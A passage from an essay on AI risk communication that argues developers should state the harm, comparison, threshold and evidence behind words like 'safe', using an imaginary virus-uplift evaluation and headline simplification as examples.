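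The museum did standardize its records, giving collectors forms and exact instructions for noting where and when they had found an animal. The United States and China could likewise leave "incident" undefined but agree on what each report must contain, such as the date, the systems affected, the damage and a contact person.

### Saying it without the word

The remaining option is to apply Chalmers's test in advance and leave out the disputed word. In place of "safe" or "dangerous", a developer would state the harm, the user, the comparison, the cut-off and the evidence. Here is how a company might do this for an imaginary model:

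"We tested whether the model helps people without laboratory training grow a virus. Four of the 100 people who used the model and a web search succeeded, as did four of the 100 who used only the search. We would have delayed the release if the model's users had succeeded twice as often."

A critic can now object that four successes in each group are too few to rule out a doubling. Another can say that the company should have tested trained biologists, or that even a 50% increase would be too much. Critics could not have made these points so precisely if the company had only said "the model is safe". Readers may still disagree about how likely a disaster is, but they will know what the company has claimed.

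This works best when the writer knows which details matter and is free to publish them. A company may have good reason to keep some details of its weapons-related tests secret. It may also have to use a particular word because a law or contract requires it. If a statute requires a company to say whether a risk is "material", the company has to use that word, but it can explain what it takes the word to mean.

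The most serious objection to replacing a word like "safe" with a more exact statement is that other people will put the word back. A minister who has to approve or refuse a model may want a one-sentence answer on whether it is safe, and a journalist has to fit a headline. OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" became "may" in the headlines the same day. When a statement is long and exact, readers are more likely to see someone else's summary of it first.

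Budescu's format is a compromise that keeps the short word and puts its meaning next to it. A company could write "low risk (novices succeed less than twice as often as with a web search)" wherever it now writes "low risk". A journalist could still leave out the words in brackets, but readers of the original would no longer have to find the definition in a separate document.
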